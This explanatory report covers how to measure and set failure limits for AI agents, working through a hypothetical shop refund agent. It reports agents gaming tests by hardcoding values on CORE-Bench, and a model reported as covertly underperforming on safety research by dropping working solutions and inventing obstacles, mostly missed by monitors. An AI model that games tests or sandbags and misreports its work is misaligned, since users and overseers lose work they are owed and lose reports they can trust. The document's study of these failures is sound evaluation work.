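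The estimate of t rests on just 20 wrong outputs, and uncertainty about s and t carries over into p. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected figure:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × t(1 − t)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

Here n is the number of outputs that the judge assessed, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs that the experts labelled. With n = 10,000, m₀ = 20 and m₁ = 380, the 95% margin of error is about ±3.1 percentage points. But the experts' sample alone gives an estimate for p of 380/400 = 95%, with a margin of only about ±2.1 points. In this case the shop would do better to report that estimate and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues also find that the corrected figure improves on human review alone only for some combinations of p, s and t.

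Another method starts from the experts' figure and uses the judge for a small adjustment. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares the Rogan–Gladen formula with this method, called PPI++:

p = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate in the sample)

The weight λ is chosen to minimise the variance, and is about 0.43 with the shop's numbers. If the judge passed 91.25% of the sample but only 90.25% of the whole month's requests, the sample was probably a little easier than the month, so the estimate would fall from 95% to about 94.6%. The margin shrinks only modestly, from 2.1 points to about 1.8. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ also performed much better than the older formula when the judge was poor.

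With the older formula, the shop could estimate s and t once and reuse them in later months without new labels, but this works only while the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler shows that, on biology questions, one judge's s + t − 1 was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. Reusing one model's error rates for both led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. The shop should therefore have experts label a new sample whenever it changes the agent's model or the judge.

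It should also check s + t − 1 before using the formula, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. Im's figures imply that GPT-4.1 mini passed about 97% of correctly handled conversations and rejected only about 8% of the others. For that judge, s + t − 1 is about 0.04, so the formula would multiply an error in the pass rate more than twentyfold, and no other calculation could make the judge's results reliable. For GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy, s + t − 1 is just under 0.5.

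### Complaints and reversals

Customer complaints and payments reversed by a bank provide evidence about past outputs without any review. *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends tracking such signals from the first day, along with how often users repeat a request, give up, or rewrite what the agent produced. Each signal is only loosely related to correctness. For example, users also give up because they are interrupted. Some signals take days or weeks to appear. Errors in the customer's favour are also less likely to show up, since a customer who is refunded 50 euros for a 30-euro toaster has little reason to complain.

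The post's remedy is to keep two figures, a fast one from these signals and a slower one from grading a random 1–10% of traffic, which is 100 to 1,000 requests a month for the shop. If the fast figure is bad but the graded one is good, customers have probably started using the service differently, and the shop should find out how. If complaints stay low while graded quality falls, which is the dangerous case, the shop should act as though it had used up its error budget and stop trusting the fast figure until someone has repaired it. In the days before the grades arrive, the dashboard should read "unknown", because a green light would suggest that someone had checked the outputs.

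### A wrong hospital figure from a valid query

All these validators can work from the final result alone, but an error is often easier to catch at the step where it starts. Thoughtworks' *An operating model for enterprise AI agent reliability* (2026), an article from a software consultancy, describes an agent that answered a question about hospital readmissions of patients with congestive heart failure. The agent wrote a valid database query, nothing crashed, and the figure looked plausible. The figure was wrong because three errors had accumulated: the clinical terminology was out of date, the descriptions of what the data meant were incomplete, and the agent had misread the request. The company's evaluation had confirmed only that the process ran from end to end.

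Thoughtworks proposes that each layer of such a system should have a written statement of what it must preserve, with tests to enforce it. Checks like these would have had a good chance of catching the three errors:

| Layer | Error | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical terms | Outdated terminology | Compare the list of diagnosis codes with the current official release, and stop if it is older |
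| Meaning of the data | Incomplete descriptions | Refuse to use a field without a full definition, and run the query on a few patients whose readmissions are known |
| The request | Wrong interpretation | Show the user which patients, period and measure the agent has chosen before the query runs |

A companion article, Thoughtworks' *How data agents fail and why its a context problem*, describes a very similar error in more detail. A user asked for the readmission rate among members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older people. Two databases used different names for the insurance plans, and the agent merged Medicare Advantage with Original Medicare under their shared label, "Medicare". Its query accurately selected everyone with that label.

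The output passed checks on syntax, data types, row counts and formatting because the query and the results matched the agent's mistaken idea of the group. A clinical reviewer noticed the error days later. Nobody can belong to both plans at once, so a rule that the result must contain no Original Medicare members would have caught the error immediately. Analysts knew this fact, but no one had written it down where a program could use it. The refund agent could fail in the same way if the order database recorded prices before discounts and the payment system recorded them after. A customer who had used a voucher would get back more than she paid, and the rule against refunds above the order price would not prevent it.

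Thoughtworks recommends turning every failure a person finds into a permanent test and then looking for the same weakness elsewhere. For example, if a reviewer spots a wrong date range, the team adds a test for date ranges and checks the other queries that depend on the same code.

Adding more checks during a task doesn't always help, though. Im also tried a model that examined each proposed change before the agent could make it. In the strictest version, the model blocked the change if the agent's corrections failed to satisfy it. This did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. The checking model received only the first 800 characters of each message, and in one retail conversation the order's status began at character 950. Without the text showing that the order was still pending, the model rejected a legitimate change five times, and the harness then ended the conversation. A shop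 that installs a validator has to test it as carefully as it tests the agent, with good outputs as well as bad ones.

### Errors in the answer key

Test sets contain errors too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compared agents' results on all 50 τ-bench airline tasks with their results on the 26 sound ones. The Princeton researchers left out the other 24 because Cuadron and colleagues had found in 2025 that they had faults such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. On the sound tasks, accuracy was higher for every agent, and predictability and safety were better for almost every agent. Calibration improved most, since a wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it has solved a task and reported high confidence. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks had not caused most of the weakness in those two areas.

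Faults in a benchmark can lower some agents' scores and raise others'. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, repaired tasks that no agent could pass, and strong models' scores on those tasks rose substantially. It also changed the scoring to count empty or malformed outputs as failures, and small models lost a large part of their scores. The original benchmark had therefore understated the gap between strong and weak models.

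The shop can look for such faults in its own tests by examining failed runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives a procedure that a person or a model can follow. If the agent clearly broke a written rule or ignored what the customer asked for, the failure is genuine. If it did neither, and an error or ambiguity in the task best explains the result, the task needs repair. Because the procedure covers only failed runs, it finds answer keys that are too strict but misses those that pass bad work.

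### Passing a test without doing the task

τ-bench has that second fault as well. In some tasks the right course is to refuse the customer's request, which leaves the database as it was. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that an agent which does nothing also leaves the database as it was. Such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 30% and GPT-4.1 16% on the airline tasks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran many models in one general-purpose harness. A shop that compared only payment records would make the same mistake, and would give full marks to an agent that ignored every customer who wasn't entitled to a refund. It has to check the reply too.

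Capable agents sometimes find such gaps themselves. When the leaderboard's researchers read the logs from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, they found that some agents had passed by taking shortcuts, such as writing fixed values into the code. The final answers were right, so the shortcuts were visible only in the logs. Rerunning a test with different numbers would expose many fixed values without anyone reading logs.

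Reduced effort is harder to detect, because incomplete work may look like the result of a difficult task. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI described how its model GPT-6 Astra, when staff used it for AI safety research, dropped working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitors did not flag most of these sessions as misaligned behaviour.

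OpenAI measured the problem with pairs of coding tasks, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report. The tasks in each pair had the same technical content and differed only in whether the names, comments and documentation presented the work as safety research or capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list when the work was presented as safety research, and 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. The gap almost vanished when the researchers left out runs in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. They found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research, and thought excessive caution was the most likely explanation. They also found that, in certain tests, one of the automatic graders used in training scored covertly reduced help higher than either full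 help or an open refusal, but they couldn't establish that this grader had caused the behaviour.

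## How low must the failure rate be, and how can that be shown?

So far, the shop's 98% objective has had no justification. The shop could base one on what a failure costs, how often the people or software now doing the work get it wrong, and whether anyone can undo the result.

### Grounds for a target

Cost is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose an average failure costs the shop 25 euros in lost money and staff time. The 200 failures that a 98% objective allows then cost 5,000 euros a month. A 99% objective would halve that, so it is worthwhile if the extra checks cost less than 2,500 euros a month. Halving failures again, to 99.5%, would save only another 1,250 euros and would probably cost more than the first halving. The shop's accounts don't include harm to customers, though. When the agent wrongly refuses a 300-euro refund, the shop keeps the money, so it has to assign a cost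 to such errors deliberately.

If employees handled these requests before the agent did, their error rate is the natural comparison. The shop should measure it the same way as the agent's, by having an expert rework a random sample of old cases without seeing the original decisions. Comparing the agent's reviewed errors with the number of complaints about staff would make the staff look more accurate than they were, because most errors never lead to a complaint. Even a fair comparison of averages can mislead, because ten employees will probably misread a new policy in different ways, whereas one agent may misread it the same way in every case it handles.

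Google advises against basing a target on current performance alone, because this can commit a team to a stricter target than users need. It accepts current performance as a starting point when a team has nothing better. The staff's error rate can likewise serve as a starting point, but on its own it may also lead to a stricter target than users need. Google also recommends recording the reasoning behind a target, even if someone made the number up, so that later engineers don't mistake a guess for a finding.

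An error that the shop can reverse does much less harm than one it can't. The shop can follow a confusing reply with a clearer one, but it will rarely recover money from a stranger's account. An error is reversible only if someone notices it in time, and the shop can sometimes allow more time by delaying the agent's actions. If it holds every payment for a day before releasing it, it can cancel any wrong payment caught that day, so it can accept a higher failure rate from the agent.

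### Separate limits for separate harms

On these grounds, different failures need different limits, so a single percentage isn't enough. Google suggests sorting requests into groups and setting an objective for each, such as 99.99% availability for paying customers and 99.9% for free users. For the refund agent, it makes more sense to group failures by the harm they do. The figures below are invented.

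| Failure | Example | Cost of one | Can the shop undo it? | Limit | Allowed in 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor wording | The decision is right, but the customer has to write again to understand it | 2 euros | Yes, with a second message | 3% | 300 |
| Wrong amount | The agent pays 50 euros for a 30-euro toaster | 30 euros | Usually, if someone notices | 1% | 100 |
| Unauthorised change | The agent pays a stranger or alters a customer's bank details | 500 euros | Rarely | 0.01% | 1 |

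Poor wording doesn't count against the 98% objective, because the decision is right and the reply is true. Wrong amounts, unauthorised changes and other failures, such as wrongly declined claims, all count, and their total must not exceed the budget of 200.

On cost alone, the shop could tolerate six unauthorised changes a month as easily as 100 wrong amounts, since either would cost it 3,000 euros. It allows only one unauthorised change because the money rarely comes back and the harm falls on customers who did nothing. An agent with 50 wrong amounts and 20 unauthorised changes would have only 70 failures against a total limit of 200, but the shop should still take it out of service because it exceeded the limit on unauthorised changes.

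### Limits in aviation and industrial safety

Aviation sets stricter limits for failures with worse effects. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Advisory Circular 25.1309, allows a failure condition about once in 100,000 flight hours if its effects are "major", once in 10 million if "hazardous" and once in a billion if "catastrophic". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites the limit for catastrophic failures as a model for tying a target to its consequences.

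The same paper gives the strictest grade for industrial safety equipment, safety integrity level 4, as a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. That figure is the lower limit of the level 4 range in the standard, IEC 61508. For equipment that acts only when something has gone wrong, such as an emergency shutdown valve, the range runs from one in 100,000 up to one in 10,000 each time the equipment has to act.

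The shop's limit on unauthorised changes, one in 10,000 requests, is the same rate as the least strict end of that band, but it would allow much more frequent failures. A shutdown valve might have to act only once a year, so at that rate it would fail about once in 10,000 years. The refund agent handles enough requests that it would fail every month. Assessing safety therefore requires multiplying the probability of failure per task by the number of tasks.

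### How errors add up over a long task

A task with many steps needs a much lower error rate at each one. Suppose that each of n steps succeeds with probability r, that the steps fail independently of one another, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Then

probability of success = r^n

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes a 50-step task 61% of the time (0.99^50). To complete 95% of 50-step tasks, it needs a success rate of about 99.9% per step (0.95^(1/50)). The refund agent has only four steps (look up the order, check the policy, pay, reply), so it needs about 99.5% per step to reach 98% overall.

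The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, the uncorrected error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and success over 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%. Errors may also cluster in difficult tasks. If the agent never errs on nine tasks in ten and errs on 10% of the steps in the rest, it still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes about 90% of tasks instead of 61%.

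If errors occurred independently at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square its probability of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough test of this. It estimates that in October 2026 the company's coding agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring that gives about 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but OpenAI's estimate is 35%. In March, the estimate for the shorter tasks was 23%, which gives about 5% for the longer ones, compared with an estimate of 13%. So success fell more slowly with length than independent errors would imply.

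This doesn't prove that the agents are good at recovering, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. OpenAI's tasks do vary in difficulty, as the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

Better evidence of clustering comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models by running each one several times on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an agent built on GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, where it succeeds about half the time. It always succeeded at around a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, only one task in 64 would have had six successes in six runs. The outcome depended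 mostly on the task, so rerunning the agent on a task it always fails would only waste money.

Errors can also make further errors more likely, and then the simple formula is too optimistic. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing the AI agents that companies use, defines k as the average number of further failures that one failure causes, and recommends keeping it below 1. If k is 0.5, each original error leads to an average of two errors in total, including itself (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If k is 0.9, the total is ten. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent mistakes a harmless login for a break-in and records its conclusion in shared notes, and other agents that read them lock people out of their accounts. The refund agent could similarly repeat an error, on a smaller scale, if it saved a mistaken note such as "lamps never need a photograph"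 and relied on it in later cases.

### Stricter requirements mean shorter tasks

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows that the more reliable an agent must be, the shorter the tasks it can take on. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a person would take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length at which METR predicts success 80% of the time, is always shorter. The horizons don't measure the agent's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

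METR estimates an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, according to the commentator Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR is less sure of the strongest models' 50% horizons. On the day it added this model to its page, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), described the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

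Horizons in everyday work are far shorter. Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, using figures the companies have published about their own staff's use of agents. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. OpenAI's agents succeed at nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so requiring 80% success instead of about 50% seems to shorten the tasks they can handle by a factor of about ten.

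The shop wants 98%, which is a much bigger demand than 80%. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily with the logarithm of task length:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50% horizon)^b)

If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours, b is about 0.86 and the curve gives a 98% horizon of six or seven minutes. I would not rely on that number. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming the curve's shape, and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A 98% horizon could therefore lie almost anywhere in that range.

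METR declines to publish even a 99% time horizon, the task length at which an AI agent is expected to succeed 99% of the time. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially. METR does expect horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

The published estimates are already uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the set included 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons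 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change how fast they double.

METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic marking, and METR finds that agents do worse on messier work. A long 50% horizon is therefore no evidence of 98% reliability, even on tasks that take a person a few minutes, so a shop still has to test the agent on refunds.

### How many clean tasks are enough?

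Suppose experts review 400 random requests and find that the agent handled 392 correctly, or exactly 98%. The true rate for the month could be higher or lower, because another 400 requests would have given a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. Wilson's method, which suits rates close to 100%, gives an interval from 96.1% to 99.0%, so the shop can't tell from this sample whether the agent is meeting its objective.

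The calculation is simplest when reviewers find no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tasks are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, 300 tasks without a failure give 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 tasks without a failure.

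Even one failure considerably raises the number of independent tasks the shop needs to support a failure-rate limit with 95% confidence. This table gives the approximate numbers.

| Failures found | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% | Limit of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 | 77,500 |

The shop has to choose a row before it starts reviewing. If it keeps reviewing until the numbers happen to look good, it will sometimes approve an agent whose failure rate is over the limit.

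With a small sample, a good agent can also fail the test. Suppose the shop reviews 775 requests and accepts up to three wrong amounts. An agent that gets 0.5% of amounts wrong, half the limit, would make four or more errors and fail over half the time. With 2,000 reviews, the shop could accept up to 12 errors, and the same agent would pass about 79% of the time. These figures assume that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 80%, the shop would have to review a quarter more requests.

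No team of experts can check 30,000 requests, or three months of the shop's traffic, for unauthorised changes. A program could do part of this by comparing the account that received each payment with the account on file. In practice, only an automatic check can cover enough cases for the strictest limits.

### Related tasks and changing models

The rule of three assumes that the tasks are independent and represent the work the shop cares about. Telukunta and colleagues apply it to a survey of 35 companies' publicly described agent systems, none of which showed any control over how agents affect one another. They put the true share of systems with such controls below 8.6% (3/35). But the survey covered only systems that somebody had chosen to write about, and it counted a control as absent if nobody had published evidence of it. The 8.6% limit accounts for chance variation in the sample but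 not for these two problems.

Test sets for agents usually fail on independence. The shop might write 300 test cases and run each ten times to get 3,000 runs. If every case always gives the same result, the extra runs add nothing, and 3,000 clean runs support a limit of 1% instead of 0.1%. For correlations in between, there is a standard correction:

effective number of tasks = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

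Here m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and if none of them fails, they support an upper limit of about 0.55% on the failure rate. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the correlation can be high. Rewording each case ten times would help less than it seems, because the ten versions would still share the same order, customer and policy clause.

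Random samples of live requests avoid this problem when the shop wants to estimate last month's failure rate. They predict next month's rate less well, because failures often share a cause. Even a large sample from the month before the careless policy edit would not have included any of the 60 wrong refunds it caused in one afternoon. To learn how often such events happen, the shop has to track failures over many months, since each month counts as roughly one observation.

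The evidence also applies to only one version of the agent. A new model, a revised policy or a different tool can introduce new errors. Showing that unauthorised changes stay below 0.01% takes three months of traffic without any such change, and METR added three new OpenAI models to its page between 4 February and 10 April 2026. A shop that adopted every release at that pace would never finish a test. It can save some effort by running the old and new versions on the same past requests, with payments disabled, and having experts review only the cases where the two disagree. This works well for finding new errors, but it misses any that both versions make.

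### The limits of testing

Testing is an impractical way to demonstrate very low failure rates. Two papers from 1993 made this argument about safety-critical software. One of them, Ricky Butler and George Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed how long the tests would have to run. By the rule of three, showing that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 342 years.

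Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of building several versions of a program separately and multiplying their failure rates. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 cases would both fail on the same case once in 100 million only if their failures were independent, and nobody can confirm independence at such low rates without running the impossibly long test. The shop would make the same mistake if it multiplied the agent's error rate by the rate at which a model judge misses errors, because an unclear policy clause could mislead both in the same case.

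Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if one starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after a period without failures there is only about an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be failure-free. By the same reasoning, a refund agent that has handled 3,000 requests without a failure has about a 50% chance of doing the same for the next 3,000, and about a 23% chance (3,000/13,000) for a month of 10,000.

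The refund agent doesn't need aviation's failure rates, but its limit on unauthorised changes is already hard to test. It is easier to remove the agent's ability to make those changes. Telukunta and colleagues recommend giving each agent credentials for only the tools it needs and checking those credentials at every call. If the payment system accepts refunds only to the account that paid for the order, the agent can't send the money to another account, whatever the model writes. The shop then has to show that one short piece of ordinary software enforces the rule, which is much easier than showing that a language model will never attempt a forbidden refund. This works only for harms that a simple rule can describe, so the agent could still refund the wrong amount within the price of the order.

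### What happens as the budget runs down

A target has little effect unless people act on it. Google recommends alerts that reach engineers before a problem uses up the error budget. The refund agent's budget of 200 failures allows six or seven a day over a 30-day month. If it has failed 100 times by the tenth day, the budget will run out on the twentieth at that rate, and someone should find out why it is failing so often.

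The shop has to estimate these numbers from a sample, so its alerts will be noisy. If experts review 125 requests a week, an agent exactly on target will produce an average of 2.5 known failures a week, but by chance alone it will produce five or more in about one week in nine. One bad week therefore justifies a closer look, but it is a poor reason to shut anything down. A single unauthorised change is different because it reaches the monthly limit of one. For severe events, Telukunta and colleagues suggest a class of alerts that go directly to the responsible executive.

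Google measures service level objectives over a rolling four weeks. With a calendar month, a serious failure on the 31st would disappear from the error budget on the 1st, although customers would still remember it. Four weeks also always contain the same number of weekends.

The budget also helps a team decide what to fix first. In Google's example of a mobile game with a 97% objective, a faulty release used 13% of the four-week budget and a database server failure used 65%. But the server had failed only once in five years, while the team shipped two or three bad releases every year. Bad releases used more of the budget over time, so the team should improve its release process first.

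The written policy for an empty budget should name who takes each action and who settles disagreements about the calculation. Besides a freeze on changes, Google suggests putting reliability repairs ahead of other work. For the shop, a freeze would cover new models, new tools and edits to the policy text, except changes that fix the failures.

Freezing changes works well for a website because changes cause most of its outages, but it helps less with an agent. If the agent misjudges 3% of requests because the model is not good enough, it will keep misjudging 3% during a freeze. The shop therefore also needs a way to restrict what the agent is allowed to do.

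### Autonomy that depends on the budget

The CASE framework has a rule for this. Telukunta and colleagues calculate the error budget in the usual way and count invented actions, breaches of policy, actions outside the agent's authority and cost overruns as failures. They then make the agent's autonomy a function of what is left:

autonomy at time t = g(budget remaining at time t)

The function g may never rise as the budget falls. While plenty of budget remains, the company can widen what the agent does alone. As it shrinks, more decisions go to people, and once it is gone all expansion stops. The framework leaves the actual levels to each company. The shop might use these:

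| Budget left | Largest refund the agent may pay without approval |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | 200 euros |
| 20% to 50% | 100 euros |
| Less than 20% | 30 euros |
| None | No refund |

The rule is attractive because it addresses the agent's current failures, whereas a freeze only prevents new ones. It also bases increases in an agent's freedom on its record, when a manager might otherwise simply approve them.

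The rule is weak because it relies on the failures the shop knows about. In the invented month at the start, the shop believed 40% of its budget was left, but the agent had already exceeded it. Under the table above, the agent could still issue refunds of up to 100 euros without approval, when every refund should have needed it. Worse, a team that wants its agent to have more freedom has an incentive to look less hard for failures. The shop should therefore base the rule on an estimate from random expert review, done by someone outside the team.

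A single total also counts a cost overrun the same as a payment to a stranger. Telukunta and colleagues propose a dashboard that divides the budget by type of violation, which would let the shop sharply cut the agent's autonomy after one serious error. When the agent has less autonomy, employees have more work, probably in the same week that they are dealing with its mistakes. If the shop didn't have enough staff, customers would wait longer for their money.

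Telukunta and colleagues say they have run mechanisms for every principle in the framework on large companies' systems, but they publish no measurements of this rule's effects. Their three studies cover 62 publicly reported agent failures, 22 software tools and the 35 deployments, and none compares an agent's failures with and without the rule. All 35 deployments were at the lowest of the framework's five maturity levels, and autonomy tied to live error budgets belongs to the highest. The shop could make the comparison itself by applying the rule to some kinds of request, keeping a fixed spending limit for others, and counting wrong payments and staff hours in both groups.

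## How can an agent tell that a task is ambiguous?

A shrinking budget can limit what the refund agent does overall, but the agent still has to notice when a request is ambiguous, as when the customer's "last order" could mean the headphones or the kettle.

### What an instruction can leave open

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Scale AI, sorts the gaps in an instruction into four kinds. The researchers went through 33 office tasks and noted which missing information made agents fail or produce different results.

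| Gap | What is unclear | Office example | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result the person wants | "Write the summary" (for whom, and how long?) | "Please sort out my broken kettle" (refund or replacement?) |
| Input | The data, file or record to use | "Use the latest dataset" | "Refund my last order" |
| Context | Background knowledge, jargon or business rules | "Send the report to the team" (which team?) | The policy refunds postage to "loyal customers" without defining them |
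| Constraint | Limits and conditions on the work | "List top customers" (by revenue or by number of orders?) | Nobody has told the agent that claims above 200 euros need approval |

An agent often has to make a choice before it can finish a task with an unclear goal or input, but a missing constraint usually doesn't interrupt its work. For example, an agent that hasn't been given the 200-euro limit can pay a 400-euro claim without anything stopping it.

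### Which gaps matter

Many gaps in a task's instructions are harmless. A customer who writes "refund the kettle" without an order number has probably bought only one kettle, and the agent can look up the order. Pu and colleagues therefore judge a gap by what happens when agents attempt the incomplete task. They start with complete tasks that agents can at least partly do, and proceed in three phases.

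First, a language model picks out pieces of information that someone could remove. It scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (would a wrong value make the task fail?) and for guessability (could the agent work it out?):

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The exact name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent can't guess it. An input file that the agent could find by listing the folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

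Second, the model rewrites the task without that piece of information, either deleting it or replacing it with vague words such as "the file" or a generic phrase such as "an appropriate format".

Third, agents attempt each version several times, and the researchers compare the end states, meaning which of the task's checkpoints each run passed.

| What the runs show | Class |
|---|---|
| No run succeeds | Critical |
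| Some runs succeed, and the end states differ | Divergent |
| Every run succeeds in the same way | Benign |
| No run succeeds, but all reach the same result, and it satisfies the shortened prompt | New task, which the researchers discard |

The "new task" class is needed because removing information from a request can leave a complete request for something else. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", which is also clear. Of 233 versions of 13 office tasks, 146 were critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The final collection has 285 versions, drawn from benchmarks of office work, code repair and general tool use.

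A gap's class depends on the agent as much as on the request. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), so three runs could easily make a divergent gap look critical. On the code-repair tasks, GPT-5.2 solved none of the critical versions without help, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them. A shop that wants to know which gaps matter has to repeat the test with its own agent, for example by removing order numbers or dates from old requests and checking whether the payments change.

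### Asking too much and asking too little

Pu and colleagues then gave five models a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, a language model that knew the removed information and answered only questions about it. On the tool-use tasks, the models succeeded on average on 96% of the complete versions. On the incomplete versions, they succeeded on 44% when they could not ask questions and 73% when they could. These figures count a task as a success if at least one of three runs succeeded (pass@3), which is a lenient standard for work like refunds.

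To compare the models, the researchers calculated

gain per question = percentage points of success gained by asking / total number of questions

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points from 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points, but from about 480 questions, or 0.07 points per question. The table's last two columns cover only runs in which the agent asked a question, and give the share of those runs where a model judge found that it had asked too much or too little.

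| Model | Success without asking | Gain from asking | Gain per question | Asked too much | Asked too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 31 points | 0.15 | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 32 points | 0.17 | 22% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 26 points | 0.16 | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 21 points | 0.15 | 8% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 32 points | 0.07 | 38% | 21% |

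GPT-5.2 asked too much, and the Gemini models asked too little. The last column understates the problem of asking too little because it excludes every run in which the agent asked nothing. All five models are about a year old, and their successors may behave differently.

A high gain per question can mean that an agent rarely asks. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the study's highest gain per question, 0.24, but it gained only 4.8 points overall, which implies about 20 questions. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and raised its success rate from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and gained nothing. The shop would do better to track the total gain and the number of needless questions separately.

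A line about the user's availability in an agent's instructions can change how often it asks questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions when its instructions described the user as very busy, 186 when they didn't mention availability, and 266 when they said the user was waiting to answer. Going from 124 to 186 questions raised the average share of checkpoints passed by 6.6 percentage points, or about 0.11 points per extra question. The next 80 questions added 2.3 points, or about 0.03 each.

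### Four ways to detect doubt

In these tests, the models themselves decided when to ask. A harness can also detect signs of uncertainty and act on them. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compares four families of methods.

| Method | Sign of doubt | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among samples | The model gives different answers to the same request | Several model calls at every step | Cost and delay |
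| Token probabilities | The model gives low probabilities to the words it writes | Access to those probabilities | Most suppliers of leading models don't provide them |
| Trained detector | A separate model predicts an error from past examples | Labelled runs, and often the model's internal values | Someone has to label the runs |
| Stated uncertainty | The model writes down how unsure it is | One ordinary model call | Overconfidence |

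Disagreement is the easiest to picture. Suppose the shop's harness asks the model ten times which order the customer means, and the answer is the headphones six times and the kettle four times. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, is then

−(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.97

which is close to the maximum of 1 for two options. But a model that always takes "last" to mean "ordered last" would answer "headphones" ten times and score 0, and the request would be just as ambiguous as before. Samples can also disagree because a task is hard. One variant separates the two causes by writing several clarified versions of the request and answering each. If the answers differ between the versions but agree within each one, the request is at fault.

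Token probabilities can also reflect uncertainty about wording rather than meaning. A model may assign similar probabilities to "refund" and "reimburse", though the choice makes no difference to the customer, so some methods give more weight to the words that carry the meaning.

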